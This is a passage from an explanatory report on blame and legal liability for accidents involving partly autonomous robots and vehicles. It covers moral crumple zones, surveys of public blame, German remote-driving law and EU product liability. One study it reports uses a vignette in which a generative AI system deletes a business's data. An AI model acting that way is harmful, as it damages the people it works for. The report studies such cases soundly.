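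Their account is harder to apply, though, because, as they acknowledge, people who agree on tracking can still disagree about whose reasons count, and so about whether a system achieves it. The ResQu score is more useful for testing the narrower claim that a named person makes the decision. Douer and Meyer mention the EU's data protection law, which restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation might try to comply by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. If the records showed a score close to 0, it would be hard to argue that the employee was deciding anything.

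### Duties without influence

An operator with a low score may still have neglected a duty. Someone who comes to work after a sleepless night and misses an alarm cannot escape blame by proving they were too tired to react. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain this through tracing, the idea that a person who could not meet the conditions for responsibility at the moment of the accident may still be responsible because of something they did earlier, when they could. A score based on the final decision leaves out such earlier acts, which include accepting the job, skipping the training and failing to report a fault.

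The score also averages over all decisions, regardless of how serious they are. Suppose an operator reverses only one recommendation in a thousand, but each reversal prevents a death. If "stop" and "go" are equally common, the score is 0.01. An employer could still reasonably insist that this operator stay alert, because the job exists for those rare interventions.

The reply is that a duty without real influence is unfair. Douer and Meyer call a duty without authority a "responsibility–authority double bind". For example, an operator might be responsible for preventing collisions but need a manager's permission to stop the arm. Formal authority is not enough either. The operator in the storeroom example had it, but had only half a second to use it. Blaming such operators can hide the real cause of an accident, and *Hiding Behind Machines* warns that they may become scapegoats for technical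 failures.

This reply still holds even if the operator accepted the duty. Tracing places responsibility at an earlier time, but only if the person had a real choice then and some idea of what could follow. The sleepless operator could have reported unfit for work. Better preparation would not have given the storeroom operator more than half a second to respond, and she may have accepted the job because the employer said that supervision was enough to prevent accidents. In that case, the earlier decision that matters is the employer's.

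An operator's duty to prevent harm should therefore cover only what they could have influenced, at the time or beforehand. The cheese factory's operator could not usefully question a single alert, but could report that false alerts kept occurring. A manager who received that report and did nothing would be more responsible than the operator who pressed the button.

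## Whom people blame when a partly autonomous robot does harm

Most of the five employees questioned at the cheese factory blamed an operator whose ResQu score was 0. Five people are too few to generalize from, but other researchers have described imaginary accidents to thousands of people and asked whom they blame. Their answers are an imperfect guide to how jurors, journalists and managers might judge a real operator.

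### The moral crumple zone

Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), and Douer and Meyer use it for an operator who bears the consequences when a system fails. Elish argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even one with little control, and that this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filter whose blockage began the accident.

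Another example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber's software misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features were off while that software was driving. But video showed the safety driver glancing down before the crash, and press coverage soon focused on her. The local police chief at first thought the Uber was probably not at fault.

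Elish acknowledges that the operators at Three Mile Island made mistakes, but argues that they received more blame than their control over the system justified. This is hard to test because people disagree about how much blame would have been fair. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had failed, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public.

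Elish chose accidents that illustrate moral crumple zones, so these cases cannot show how common such zones are. Researchers can use surveys and experiments to ask many people whom they blame for an accident.

### The iRobotSurgeon survey

*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey that ran throughout 2020 and drew 2,191 complete responses from 78 countries. The researchers recruited some respondents through their social networks and paid others a dollar through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so the sample does not represent the public of any country.

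Each participant read five short invented stories about a patient who came to harm, and after each one chose who was most responsible: the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or someone else. The stories covered three levels of autonomy, a simpler scale than the one Lee and colleagues used for surgical robots. Jamjoom and colleagues report some of the shares below directly, and the rest follow from their totals and test statistics.

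| Level | What happened | Surgeon | Manufacturer | Hospital | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A surgeon steering a robot from another country cuts a major blood vessel | 68%, plus 9% for a support surgeon | 8% | 11% | 4% |
| 1 | A robotic telescope misleads the surgeon about where a vessel is, and the vessel is cut | 21% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | A robot misplaces a screw in the spine, although the surgeon programmed it correctly | 24% | 63% | 10% | 3% |
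| 3 | A robot replaces a hip as planned, but the patient has worse pain | 46% | 14% | 19% | 22% |
| 3 | A robot performs a cancer operation that it devised, and cannot manage a complication | 33% | 37% | 23% | 7% |

Jamjoom and colleagues conclude that, up to a point, people blamed surgeons less as robots took over more of the decisions. Judging by the table, though, the kind of failure, which changed along with the autonomy, seems to have mattered more. The first two stories have the same level of autonomy, yet the manufacturer's share rises from 8 to 70 per cent because the second includes a malfunction.

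In the hip story, nobody made an obvious mistake. Almost half of the respondents chose the surgeon, who had recommended the operation and supervised the robot. More than half of all the "other" answers in the survey were also given for this story, and the most common comment with those answers was that no one was responsible.

The cancer story comes closest to a moral crumple zone, because the surgeon only referred the patient. Trials had shown that the robot's technique was better than existing treatments, so the referral was hard to fault. Surprisingly, a third of respondents still held the surgeon most responsible, though slightly more chose the manufacturer. Each respondent could name only one party, so the survey cannot show how they would have divided the blame.

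A cleaner test would keep the injury the same and change only the robot's role. For example, the screw could be misplaced by a surgeon working by hand, by a robot following the surgeon's plan, or by a robot following its own plan.

### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Awad et al. (2020) kept the harm constant. In most of their vignettes, a car with a main driver and a backup driver kills one pedestrian. Either driver can be a person or a machine. In one version, the main driver is on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerves into the pedestrian. In the other, both make a mistake: the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the backup fails to swerve away.

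The first experiment in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, a preprint by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), took place in September 2017. The 786 US participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the preprint gives the averages of the two ratings.

| Main driver | Backup driver | Who made a mistake | Human's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
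| Human | Machine | Machine | 19 | 84 |
| Machine | Human | Human | 87 | 16 |
| Human | Machine | Both | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | Both | 73 | 57 |
| Human | Human | Both | 74 and 74 | – |
| Machine | Machine | Both | – | 68 and 69 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants gave the machine 11 to 15 points less blame if its partner was human than if its partner was another machine.

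Awad and Levine conclude that juries may be too lenient with car manufacturers, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. Participants partly excused the machine but did not shift its blame to anyone else. The person's blame score was about the same with a machine partner as with a human one. A jury that has to divide 100 per cent of the fault might still give the person a larger share. In the fourth row, scores of 73 for the person and 57 for the machine would make the person's share 56 per cent.

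The size of the effect is also uncertain. When both human and machine made mistakes, the estimated gap between them was about 17 points in the first experiment. It was 11 points in a later experiment that presented the crash as a newspaper article, and under 3 points when the researchers repeated that experiment with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The smallest gap is unlikely to be due to chance, given the large sample, but it is weak support for a warning about juries.

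Another experiment included a fully automated car with a passenger who had no part in driving and would score 0 on the ResQu measure. Participants gave the passenger 30 points when the car swerved into the pedestrian and 33 when it failed to swerve away. When a human driver did the same things in an ordinary car, the car or its manufacturer also received 18 and 36 points respectively. Part of the passenger's score therefore probably reflects a reluctance to give anyone zero, rather than a moral crumple zone.

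These vignettes also don't specify whether the human backup had a fair chance to prevent the crash. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) come closer to Elish's claim in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, where they found that people blame drivers even for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably avoid.

### Does blaming the robot spare the operator?

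In an older experiment by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan at North Carolina State University, 164 participants read about workplace failures and divided the blame among the worker, the robot and the surroundings (Safety+Health, *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved*). The study's abstract, reprinted by Inverse, reports that workers generally received the most blame. A robot without autonomy received almost as little as the surroundings, while an autonomous one received almost as much as the worker. The university announced that people "usually blamed the robot" when it was autonomous, which goes further than the abstract.

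If an experiment makes participants divide the blame, any increase in the robot's share must reduce someone else's. Other experiments did not require this, and their results differ on whether blaming one party more means blaming another less. In *Hazardous machinery*, participants blamed a machine more when the researchers called it an "autonomous robot", but they blamed the people responsible for its safe operation about as much as before. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found that more blame for one party did mean less for the other, whether the party was a human or a machine. Their participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm in the vignette.

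McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared drivers and soldiers with people who left the same work to autonomous cars and robot soldiers. As the person became less involved in the harm, participants blamed that person less and blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives more.

These findings may be compatible if blame depends on an operator's duty as well as their involvement in the task. The people in *Hazardous machinery* were still responsible for safe operation, however autonomous the robot was, while McManus and colleagues' participants judged people who had handed their work over. If so, an employer who automates a task but still requires the operator to supervise it should expect people to keep blaming the operator. An experiment could test this by varying the operator's duty and the robot's autonomy separately.

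*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment on software whose result is consistent with Meier and colleagues'. A person and an AI system both contributed to a hacking attack. When the AI had a medium degree of agency, participants put more of the blame on whichever of the two carried out the hacking.

The robot's apparent identity may matter too. Stedtler and Leventi (2025) argue in *Who is responsible?* that when designers give robots feminine voices and service roles, people may react to the robots' errors according to stereotypes about women, and may then apply those expectations to human workers. They cite a study in which men preferred an apologetic voice assistant with a female voice to one with a male voice. The paper is a philosophical argument and reports no new experiment, and it applies more to a care robot with a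 name and a voice than to a robotic arm in a storeroom. It also cites an experiment in which people held partners more responsible if those partners seemed to have less agency, which contradicts Furlough's result.

### Operators who judge themselves

Most of these participants judged strangers. In an experiment reported in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), people used a real robot arm and commented on their own failures. The researchers recruited 23 people and analysed results from 22. Each person tried to spear pieces of food with a fork held by the arm, making five attempts in each of four modes: manual control, two forms of shared control and full autonomy.

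Only two of the 19 people who failed at least once in manual control commented on their own performance. Others wrote about the system, saying for example that it "seemed off for some reason", and one blamed the joystick. Five of the eight people who failed in the autonomous mode commented on the algorithm's failure. Javdani and colleagues infer that people judge automation more harshly than their own control.

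The users may have been partly right about the system, though. They had to control six directions of movement with a joystick that handled two at a time, and the arm always made the final downward stab automatically. The comments were also voluntary, so people who did not mention their own mistakes may still have recognised them.

In Javdani and colleagues' study of shared control, users did not blame the algorithm for its failures, such as lining up the fork badly. This resembles Awad and Levine's finding that people blame a machine less when a human shares control. The resemblance is only suggestive, however, because Javdani and colleagues give no numbers for the users' comments.

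Professionals can assign much more blame to their own side. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, for *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*. They asked the staff to imagine an ambulance that drives itself and does not require the crew to use the steering wheel or pedals, and then to choose who would be most responsible for a crash.

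| | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| Manufacturer or driving system | 8 | 9 |
| Fire department | 5 | 6 |

The staff trusted the ambulance less in an emergency, but 30 of the 34 chose the same party both times. The 18 who chose the crew both times assigned it an average of about 85 per cent of the responsibility. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi suggest that these judgments reflect professional roles. If so, they concern role responsibility rather than actual control. One participant objected and would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash.

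The staff strongly blamed crew members who were not driving, even though they would bear that blame themselves in such a crash. But the sample was small, with 34 people from one station, and the questionnaire did not describe the crash or specify whether the crew could have intervened. Some staff may have pictured a colleague who saw the danger and did nothing. Blaming the crew would be much harder to defend if they were treating a patient in the back.

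### Mock jurors and a machine that cannot pay

A court cannot order a machine to pay, even if people blame it when surveyed. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people reassign that blame. They asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in cases about generative AI, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. Each participant judged two cases and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again.

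Of the participants whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three of them initially assigned identical shares of fault, including 15 per cent to the AI, but then divided that 15 per cent very differently.

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First division, with 15% for the AI | 10% | 40% | 35% |
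| First juror's new division | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second juror's new division | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third juror's new division | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first juror treated the AI's fault as the company's, much as an employer is held responsible for an employee. The second raised every share of the fault roughly in proportion. The third reduced the company's share, even though the company had supplied the AI.

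Of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, 71 (73 per cent) moved some of its fault to the user or the victim. The user's share rose in 48 of them. If we expect every share to rise in proportion, as the second juror's did, only 27 per cent of verdicts moved extra blame to the user or victim. Which figure to use depends on whether the company should answer for everything its AI does.

The user in these cases has roughly the operator's position, so this is the most direct evidence that blame can shift from a machine to a person. It also shows that this person can be the victim, which Elish's idea leaves out. In places that apply contributory negligence, a victim with even a small share of the fault receives no compensation, so shifting a few percentage points of fault to the victim can decide a case. It is still unknown whether jurors would treat a robot arm like a chatbot.

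### From invented accidents to real ones

Vignettes give participants facts that investigators spend months looking for. The story about the misplaced screw, for example, included an investigation that cleared the surgeon. After a real accident, people often assign blame before anyone knows what the software did. In Elish's examples, the operators' mistakes became news before the defects in the system were widely understood. Experimenters could imitate this by showing one group the video of the Uber driver before describing the software's failures, and reversing the order for another group.

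Courts also restrict what a jury can decide. The jury in the Taylor case considered only the manufacturer's warnings, so its verdict would have been hard to predict from a survey that asked the public whether to blame the surgeon, the hospital or the robot. Jurors hear opposing experts and have to agree with one another, while Nguyen and colleagues' participants decided alone and online.

There is even less evidence about whom employers blame. An employer who investigates an operator may have written the training, chosen the robot and set the staffing, so blaming the operator can protect the employer. None of these studies put participants in that position. Disciplinary records would be better evidence, especially those from companies that changed a robot's autonomy but kept the same staff and tasks.

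The older results may also be out of date. Awad and Levine's first participants answered in 2017, when few people had ridden in a driverless car, and the iRobotSurgeon survey closed before the gallbladder experiments. Awad and Levine wondered whether people would judge machines differently after getting used to them. Repeating the experiments with regular robotaxi riders would be a simple way to find out.

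## German law: remote driver, technical supervisor and vehicle keeper

German road law assigns roles before any accident happens, and a person's role depends on how they control the vehicle. Someone who steers a car from a control centre is its driver, while someone who approves manoeuvres for a car that drives itself is its "technical supervisor" and has a short list of duties. In either case, the car's keeper usually has to compensate accident victims even if nobody made a mistake. The keeper (*Halter*) is the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense and controls its use, so a robotaxi's keeper would normally be the operating company.

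### Driver in one mode, supervisor in another

Germany has had national rules for remote driving since 1 December 2025, when the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (StVFernLV, 2025) took effect. The ordinance makes the remote driver the legal driver. An English version of the draft, the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), uses the wording "as long as they are executing or required to execute the control", and the final German text keeps both conditions. A remote driver who walks away from the console while the car is moving is therefore still the driver, with a driver's duties, because they are still required to control it.

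The rules for autonomous vehicles are in the Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). Since 2021 the Act has allowed such vehicles to run without a driver in approved areas. In translation, the technical supervisor is "the natural person who can deactivate this vehicle during operation" and release manoeuvres for it. In its 2023 version, the Act gives the supervisor four duties:

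- Assess a manoeuvre that the vehicle presents, and release it if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic.
- Deactivate the autonomous driving function immediately when the vehicle signals the need.
- Assess the vehicle's reports on its own condition and take any safety measures they call for.
- Contact the passengers immediately if the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, and take the necessary safety measures.

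Each of the supervisor's duties is triggered by something the vehicle does. The Act also requires the vehicle to be able to operate without permanent monitoring, so the supervisor has no listed duty to notice an error that the vehicle has missed. Waymo's remote agents are in much the same position.

A third set of rules covers a person in the driver's seat of a car with an automated driving function. This person is still the driver while the system steers. They may turn their attention away from the traffic, but must take over immediately when the system signals them to or when the need is obvious. German law therefore treats both this person and the remote driver as drivers, but not the technical supervisor.

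One employee may switch between technical supervisor and remote driver several times in a journey. The ministry's draft describes an autonomous vehicle that reaches the edge of its operating area, where a remote driver could take over. *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, by the law firm CMS, describes a self-driving delivery van that cannot reliably determine how to pass some roadworks, so a person steers it past them for a few seconds and then returns control to the van. If that person were also the van's technical supervisor, they would become a driver and then a supervisor again within a minute. The exact time of each handover could then determine who has to prove what in court.

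CMS adds that a person may monitor several vehicles as long as they actively drive only one. The ordinance forbids driving two vehicles at once but does not mention supervising a second while driving the first. However, a person steering past roadworks cannot also assess another van's proposed manoeuvre with proper care, so a company that combined the two jobs would give its employee duties that could conflict at any moment.

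### Conditions for remote driving

A vehicle keeper needs two permits. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves each vehicle together with its remote-driving equipment, and a state authority approves the area where it may run. The state authority can require a safety driver for an initial period.

The remote driver must be at least 21, have held a licence for that class of vehicle for three years, and work for the keeper under an employment contract. Both the driver and the control station must be in Germany. The training covers delay, handovers, faults in the video link, sickness caused by screens, workload and situation awareness. After training, the keeper must regularly check the driver's skill by accompanying journeys, recording them or using a simulator. These checks are a sensible answer to Bainbridge's worry about fading skills, though the ordinance does not set how often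 they are required.

The driver takes an alcohol breath test before each shift. The control station monitors whether the driver is present and attentive during the drive. If the driver ignores a warning, the vehicle must stop by itself. It also needs automatic emergency braking and may not exceed 80 km/h.

The technical annex in the Bundesgesetzblatt sets a normal limit of 0.2 seconds for the total delay, which includes both the picture's journey to the driver and the command's journey back. If the delay exceeds the limit, the station must warn the driver and display a lower speed:

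new speed = current speed × 0.2 / delay

At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.25 seconds would make the system slow the car to 40 km/h. The car then covers 2.78 metres during the delay, as it would at 50 km/h with a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the delay stayed at 0.25 seconds, the system would repeat the calculation from the lower speed and slow the car to 32 km/h, then to about 26. This is stricter than keeping the distance at 2.78 metres. Tesla has published no delay to compare with the German limit.

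If the link fails, the vehicle must detect the failure itself and enter a minimal risk condition without endangering others. The ordinance defines this condition as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The remote driver may not resume driving until someone has identified and removed the cause. At Nogales, by contrast, the crew switched off the transmitter without knowing why the aircraft was losing height.

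The keeper must record the start and end of every remote drive, and the delay throughout. For accidents, near misses, faults and emergency stops, the keeper must also record data such as speed and the commands sent to the vehicle for the ten seconds before and after, and the KBA receives these records immediately. Because the keeper also records uneventful drives, researchers could eventually calculate how often remote driving goes wrong, which they cannot do from the US crash reports. The ordinance expires on 30 November 2030, and until then each keeper must commission independent research on its effects.

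### From the victim to the manufacturer

After a collision, the keeper is the easiest party to hold liable. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes the keeper pay whenever the operation of a motor vehicle kills or injures someone or damages property. The victim does not have to prove a mistake. The main defence is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. The German parliament's research service explains in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that a technical defect or an error by the automation does not normally qualify, because it is part of the vehicle's own risk. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

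Two exceptions affect telerobots. According to the 2026 text of the Act on Verkehrslexikon, section 7 does not protect someone who was working in the vehicle's operation. A safety monitor hurt by a remote driver's mistake, as in Tesla's first Austin crash, would probably need another basis for a claim. Section 7 also exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h, unless they are autonomous vehicles operating autonomously. The keeper of a slow delivery robot could therefore be strictly liable while the robot drives itself but not while a person steers it.

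The Act also limits how much the keeper must pay under these rules. For deaths and injuries, the usual maximum is €5 million per accident, or €10 million if the harm came from the use of an automated or autonomous driving function. The higher limit does not mention remote driving, so the lower one presumably applies. If an autonomous car swerves and a remote driver takes over a second before the impact, the parties could dispute which limit applies. A victim who can prove negligence may claim more under the general law.

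Section 18 also makes the driver liable unless they prove they were not at fault, so the driver is liable if the evidence is evenly balanced. A remote driver is legally a driver, so this presumption of fault applies to them too. They should rarely have to pay personally, because the ordinance requires the vehicle's insurance to cover them.

The presumption does not extend to the technical supervisor. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the supervisor is liable under section 823 of the Civil Code, the general rule on wrongful harm. The victim must prove that the supervisor breached a duty and was at least negligent, so the claim fails if the evidence is evenly balanced. This difference is reasonable because the supervisor has less control than a driver and relies on the data the vehicle sends. But the victim knows even less about what was on the supervisor's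 screen. The Act partly makes up for this by letting people obtain the keeper's stored data when they need it for a claim.

The manufacturer is liable without fault if a defect in the product caused the harm, and may also be liable for negligence. The car club ACE points out that a defect is hard to prove after a collision between a computer-controlled car and one driven by a person. People do not always react in ways a computer can predict, so a wrong prediction need not mean that the computer was defective. This often matters little to the victim, because the keeper's insurer pays, but it makes it harder for the insurer to recover the money from the manufacturer. The parliament's research service regards dividing responsibility between insurers and manufacturers as the greatest remaining challenge.

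### Three faults

The table applies these rules to three accidents in which a pedestrian or cyclist is hurt.

| Fault | Keeper | Operator | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote driver steers the wrong way | Liable | Liable unless they prove they were not at fault | Liable if a defect contributed |
| A supervisor approves a dangerous manoeuvre | Liable | Liable if the victim proves negligence | Possibly liable, since the vehicle should have refused |
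| The radio link fails during remote driving | Liable, except in a case of force majeure | Probably able to prove absence of fault | Liable if the link or the automatic stop was defective |

In the case of the wrong steering command, the remote driver might argue that the picture arrived late. The records can show whether it did, but they may also count against the driver. If the car was travelling at 30 km/h with a delay of 0.35 seconds, it would have covered 2.9 metres during the delay, compared with 1.7 metres during a normal delay, and the station should have displayed a lower speed of 17 km/h. If the station displayed that speed and the driver carried on at 30 km/h, the delay is evidence of the driver's fault. If it did not, the evidence points towards a fault in the equipment or its maintenance.

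An autonomous van might stop behind a broken-down lorry because it cannot pass without crossing a solid line. It proposes to cross the line and sends pictures to the supervisor, who overlooks an oncoming cyclist and approves. If the pictures were too poor to judge the road ahead, the supervisor had no duty to approve and should have refused. Under the Act, the vehicle must also check a manoeuvre specified by the supervisor and reject it if it would endanger people. That provision does not expressly mention manoeuvres the vehicle itself proposed, but another requires a system for avoiding accidents. Whichever provision applies, a van that drives into a cyclist its sensors could detect has probably failed a legal requirement.

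The Act is less clear about cases where nobody is visible but someone might run into the road, as in the Austin school-bus case, because it does not specify how likely the danger must be before the vehicle has to refuse. The Waymo agent's task would also not quite match the duties listed in German law, because the agent answered a factual question and did not approve a manoeuvre. A court might still treat the answer as an approval in substance, since the car moved off in response.

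Once the connection fails, the remote driver can do nothing. At 80 km/h, a car that takes half a second to detect the failure travels 11 metres before it starts to brake. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it needs another 49 metres to stop. The ordinance lets relatively simple automation handle this stop, so the car need not meet the standard for an automated driving function. Whether the remote driver is still "required to execute the control" during those 60 metres is debatable. The answer may not affect compensation, because a driver who could not act can probably disprove fault. Disproving fault could be harder if the driver had ignored earlier warnings about the connection.

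The keeper would struggle to plead force majeure, because an ordinary network failure is foreseeable. The ordinance requires precautions against outside influences on the radio link, such as a backup connection. Deliberate jamming would be a harder case. If the car stops as designed but in a tunnel, and a lorry hits it, the keeper may have to pay even though nobody can show a defect.

### What the critics object to

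*Germany*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, collects several objections to the ordinance, including one to its legal basis, a clause in the Road Traffic Act that allows temporary exceptions for experiments. Under the clause, the ordinance must prevent risks to road safety, and critics doubt that this is possible with a delayed and sometimes faulty connection. The conference of Germany's transport ministers concluded in October 2024 that the clause was unsuitable, but the federal ministry went ahead. The limits on speed and delay weaken the safety objection but don't settle whether the clause is a valid legal basis. If a court ruled that it isn't, permit holders could face serious problems.

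Another objection is that some duties assume the driver is in the vehicle. Drivers must set up a warning triangle after a breakdown and wait at the scene after an accident, which a remote driver cannot do. The ordinance requires each system's safety plan to explain how someone will comply with such rules, perhaps by sending a colleague. That helps in practice, but Bird & Bird is right that the ordinance does not change the duties themselves, so it is uncertain whether the remote driver would be breaking the law if the colleague came too late.

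Bird & Bird also reports complaints that the ordinance places too much on the keeper, who must obtain the permits, maintain the system, and train and employ the drivers. A car-sharing company cannot hire a specialist firm to drive its cars remotely, and private owners cannot book a remote chauffeur. Commentators on the draft suggested making the firm that operates the remote-driving technology responsible for the whole system. The advantage of the employment rule is that one company controls staffing and training and also answers for accidents. But a specialist with hundreds of drivers might train them better than a small haulier with three, and licensing such specialists could keep responsibility clear without the employment rule.

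CMS reads the liability rules to mean that whoever operates the overall remote-driving system counts as the keeper. The ordinance uses the term "keeper" without this definition, so the ordinary meaning should apply. The difference would matter if a keeper relied on another firm's control centre and the two disagreed about which of them was strictly liable.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also separates the person from the driving task, but places more of the responsibility on companies. Each approved self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driver's seat who could take over is a "user-in-charge" and, while the system is driving, is immune from most offences arising from how it drives. If a journey has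 no user-in-charge, a licensed operating company must oversee it. This makes the company mainly responsible for oversight, whereas the German technical supervisor is an individual with personal duties. The British government planned to have the Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

The Act does not create the licensing system for remote driving that the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed in its February 2023 advice to the government. Under the proposal, a remote driver would be subject to the same laws as a driver in the vehicle but would not be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection. The company would be responsible for those. Victims would receive compensation without having to prove fault, and nobody could drive a car in Britain from abroad. German law treats a lost connection similarly, except that it presumes the remote driver is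 at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. The British proposal is fairer to the employee, provided that the company cannot blame every mistake on the driver.

American states differ on who operates a car with nobody at the wheel. Under California's Vehicle Code, the operator is whoever causes the autonomous technology to engage, which could be a person in a control centre. Florida and Michigan generally treat the driving system itself as the operator while it is engaged. In 2017, Texas made the system's owner the operator. These definitions mainly determine who must comply with traffic law, so they do not determine who compensates a victim.

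Treating the automated system as the legal operator protects a remote employee from tickets for decisions the software made, but someone still has to answer for the violation. California addressed this problem in a separate law that lets police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance from July 2026. If the legal operator is instead the person who engages the system, an employee who presses "start" in the morning could be the operator when the software runs a red light in the afternoon.

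### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against manufacturers. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A robot in use before then generally stays under the old rules, so courts will have to apply both sets of rules for many years.

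The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or separately. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale from an update or from the lack of a necessary safety update. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn. This partly answers Matthias's argument about learning machines, because a manufacturer who releases a robot that can learn dangerous behavior may be liable without having predicted the particular accident. Manufacturers can still defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

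The greatest change for robot accidents may be in the rules of evidence. A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but one with a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply with the order, if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. In a very complex case, a claimant who faces excessive difficulties may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

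In the case of the van and the cyclist, the claimant could point to the legal requirement that the vehicle reject dangerous manoeuvres. Proof that the vehicle failed to do so could support a presumption of defect. The claimant could also ask to see how the software factored in the supervisor's approval. The directive would help a claimant much less if a remote driver turned the wrong way, because a person's mistake is not a product defect.

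Remote assistance is harder to classify under the directive, which covers certain digital services that a product needs to perform its functions, such as the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A court would have to decide whether these services include a person responding to requests from a car. If they do, a wrong response might contribute to a defect in the car. If not, the claimant would have to rely on the rules on keeper liability and negligence.

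The directive also removes the old €500 threshold for property damage and no longer lets member states cap a manufacturer's total liability. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for professional purposes. A worker injured by the storeroom's robot arm could claim, but the company could not recover the cost of a broken shelf under the directive. An insurer that has compensated an individual can take over that person's claim, so the new rules of evidence may also help keepers' insurers recover money from manufacturers.

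### Leaving the remaining liability with manufacturers

The directive still requires a defect. In *Liability for Robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2022) propose going further with a rule they call "manufacturer residual liability". Operators and victims would bear the cost of accidents caused by their own negligence. If neither had been negligent, the manufacturer would pay, even if nobody could identify a defect.

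The argument is that both operators and manufacturers would have an incentive to prevent accidents. Operators could avoid liability by being careful, whereas they would have less reason to be careful if the manufacturer paid for every accident. Manufacturers would have to pay for the accidents that happen even when everyone is careful, which are also the ones that better engineering is most likely to prevent.

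Suppose that accidents in which nobody was negligent cost an average of €1,000 over a robot's lifetime, and that a better sensor, costing €200, reduces this to €600. If the victims bear the loss, adding the sensor only makes the robot more expensive. Under residual liability, the manufacturer bears the loss, so adding the sensor lowers its cost for accidents and the sensor from €1,000 to €800 per robot. It can then sell the safer robot for up to €200 less than a competitor without the sensor. Guerra, Parisi and Pi expect this to drive unsafe robots out of the market. They also expect operators to use robots only as much as is worthwhile, because the price would include the expected cost of accidents.

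That last step is doubtful if the customer pays a single price up front. A company that runs a robot for three shifts a day exposes people to roughly three times as much risk as one that runs it for a single shift, but the extra shifts add nothing to what it pays for accidents. A charge per hour or per mile would correct this, but the manufacturer would need reliable data on how customers use its robots.

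The larger problem is that the rule's effect depends on how negligence is defined. A manufacturer would save money each time a court found the operator negligent, and it also writes the manual. It could require the operator to "monitor the arm at all times" and then cite any lapse, even if the operator had only half a second to react. The rule would then recreate the moral crumple zone. Courts could prevent this by counting a failure as negligent only if the operator had a realistic chance to avoid the harm. They would also have to separate the employee's responsibility from the employer's, since a supervisor may be tired because the employer chose to save on staff.

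Under the proposed rule, Intuitive would have had to pay in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* if the surgeon had not been negligent, however good its warnings were. If he had been negligent in choosing an unsuitable patient, the cost would have fallen on him or, more realistically, on his insurer and employer.

The rule would also make manufacturers pay for some accidents that no research could prevent. That may be acceptable as insurance, but it raises prices without improving safety. A small manufacturer could go bankrupt before its robots injured anyone, so the rule would need compulsory insurance, with premiums that reflect how safe each robot is. If one company built the arm, another the camera and a third the software, the law would have to specify which of them was the manufacturer.

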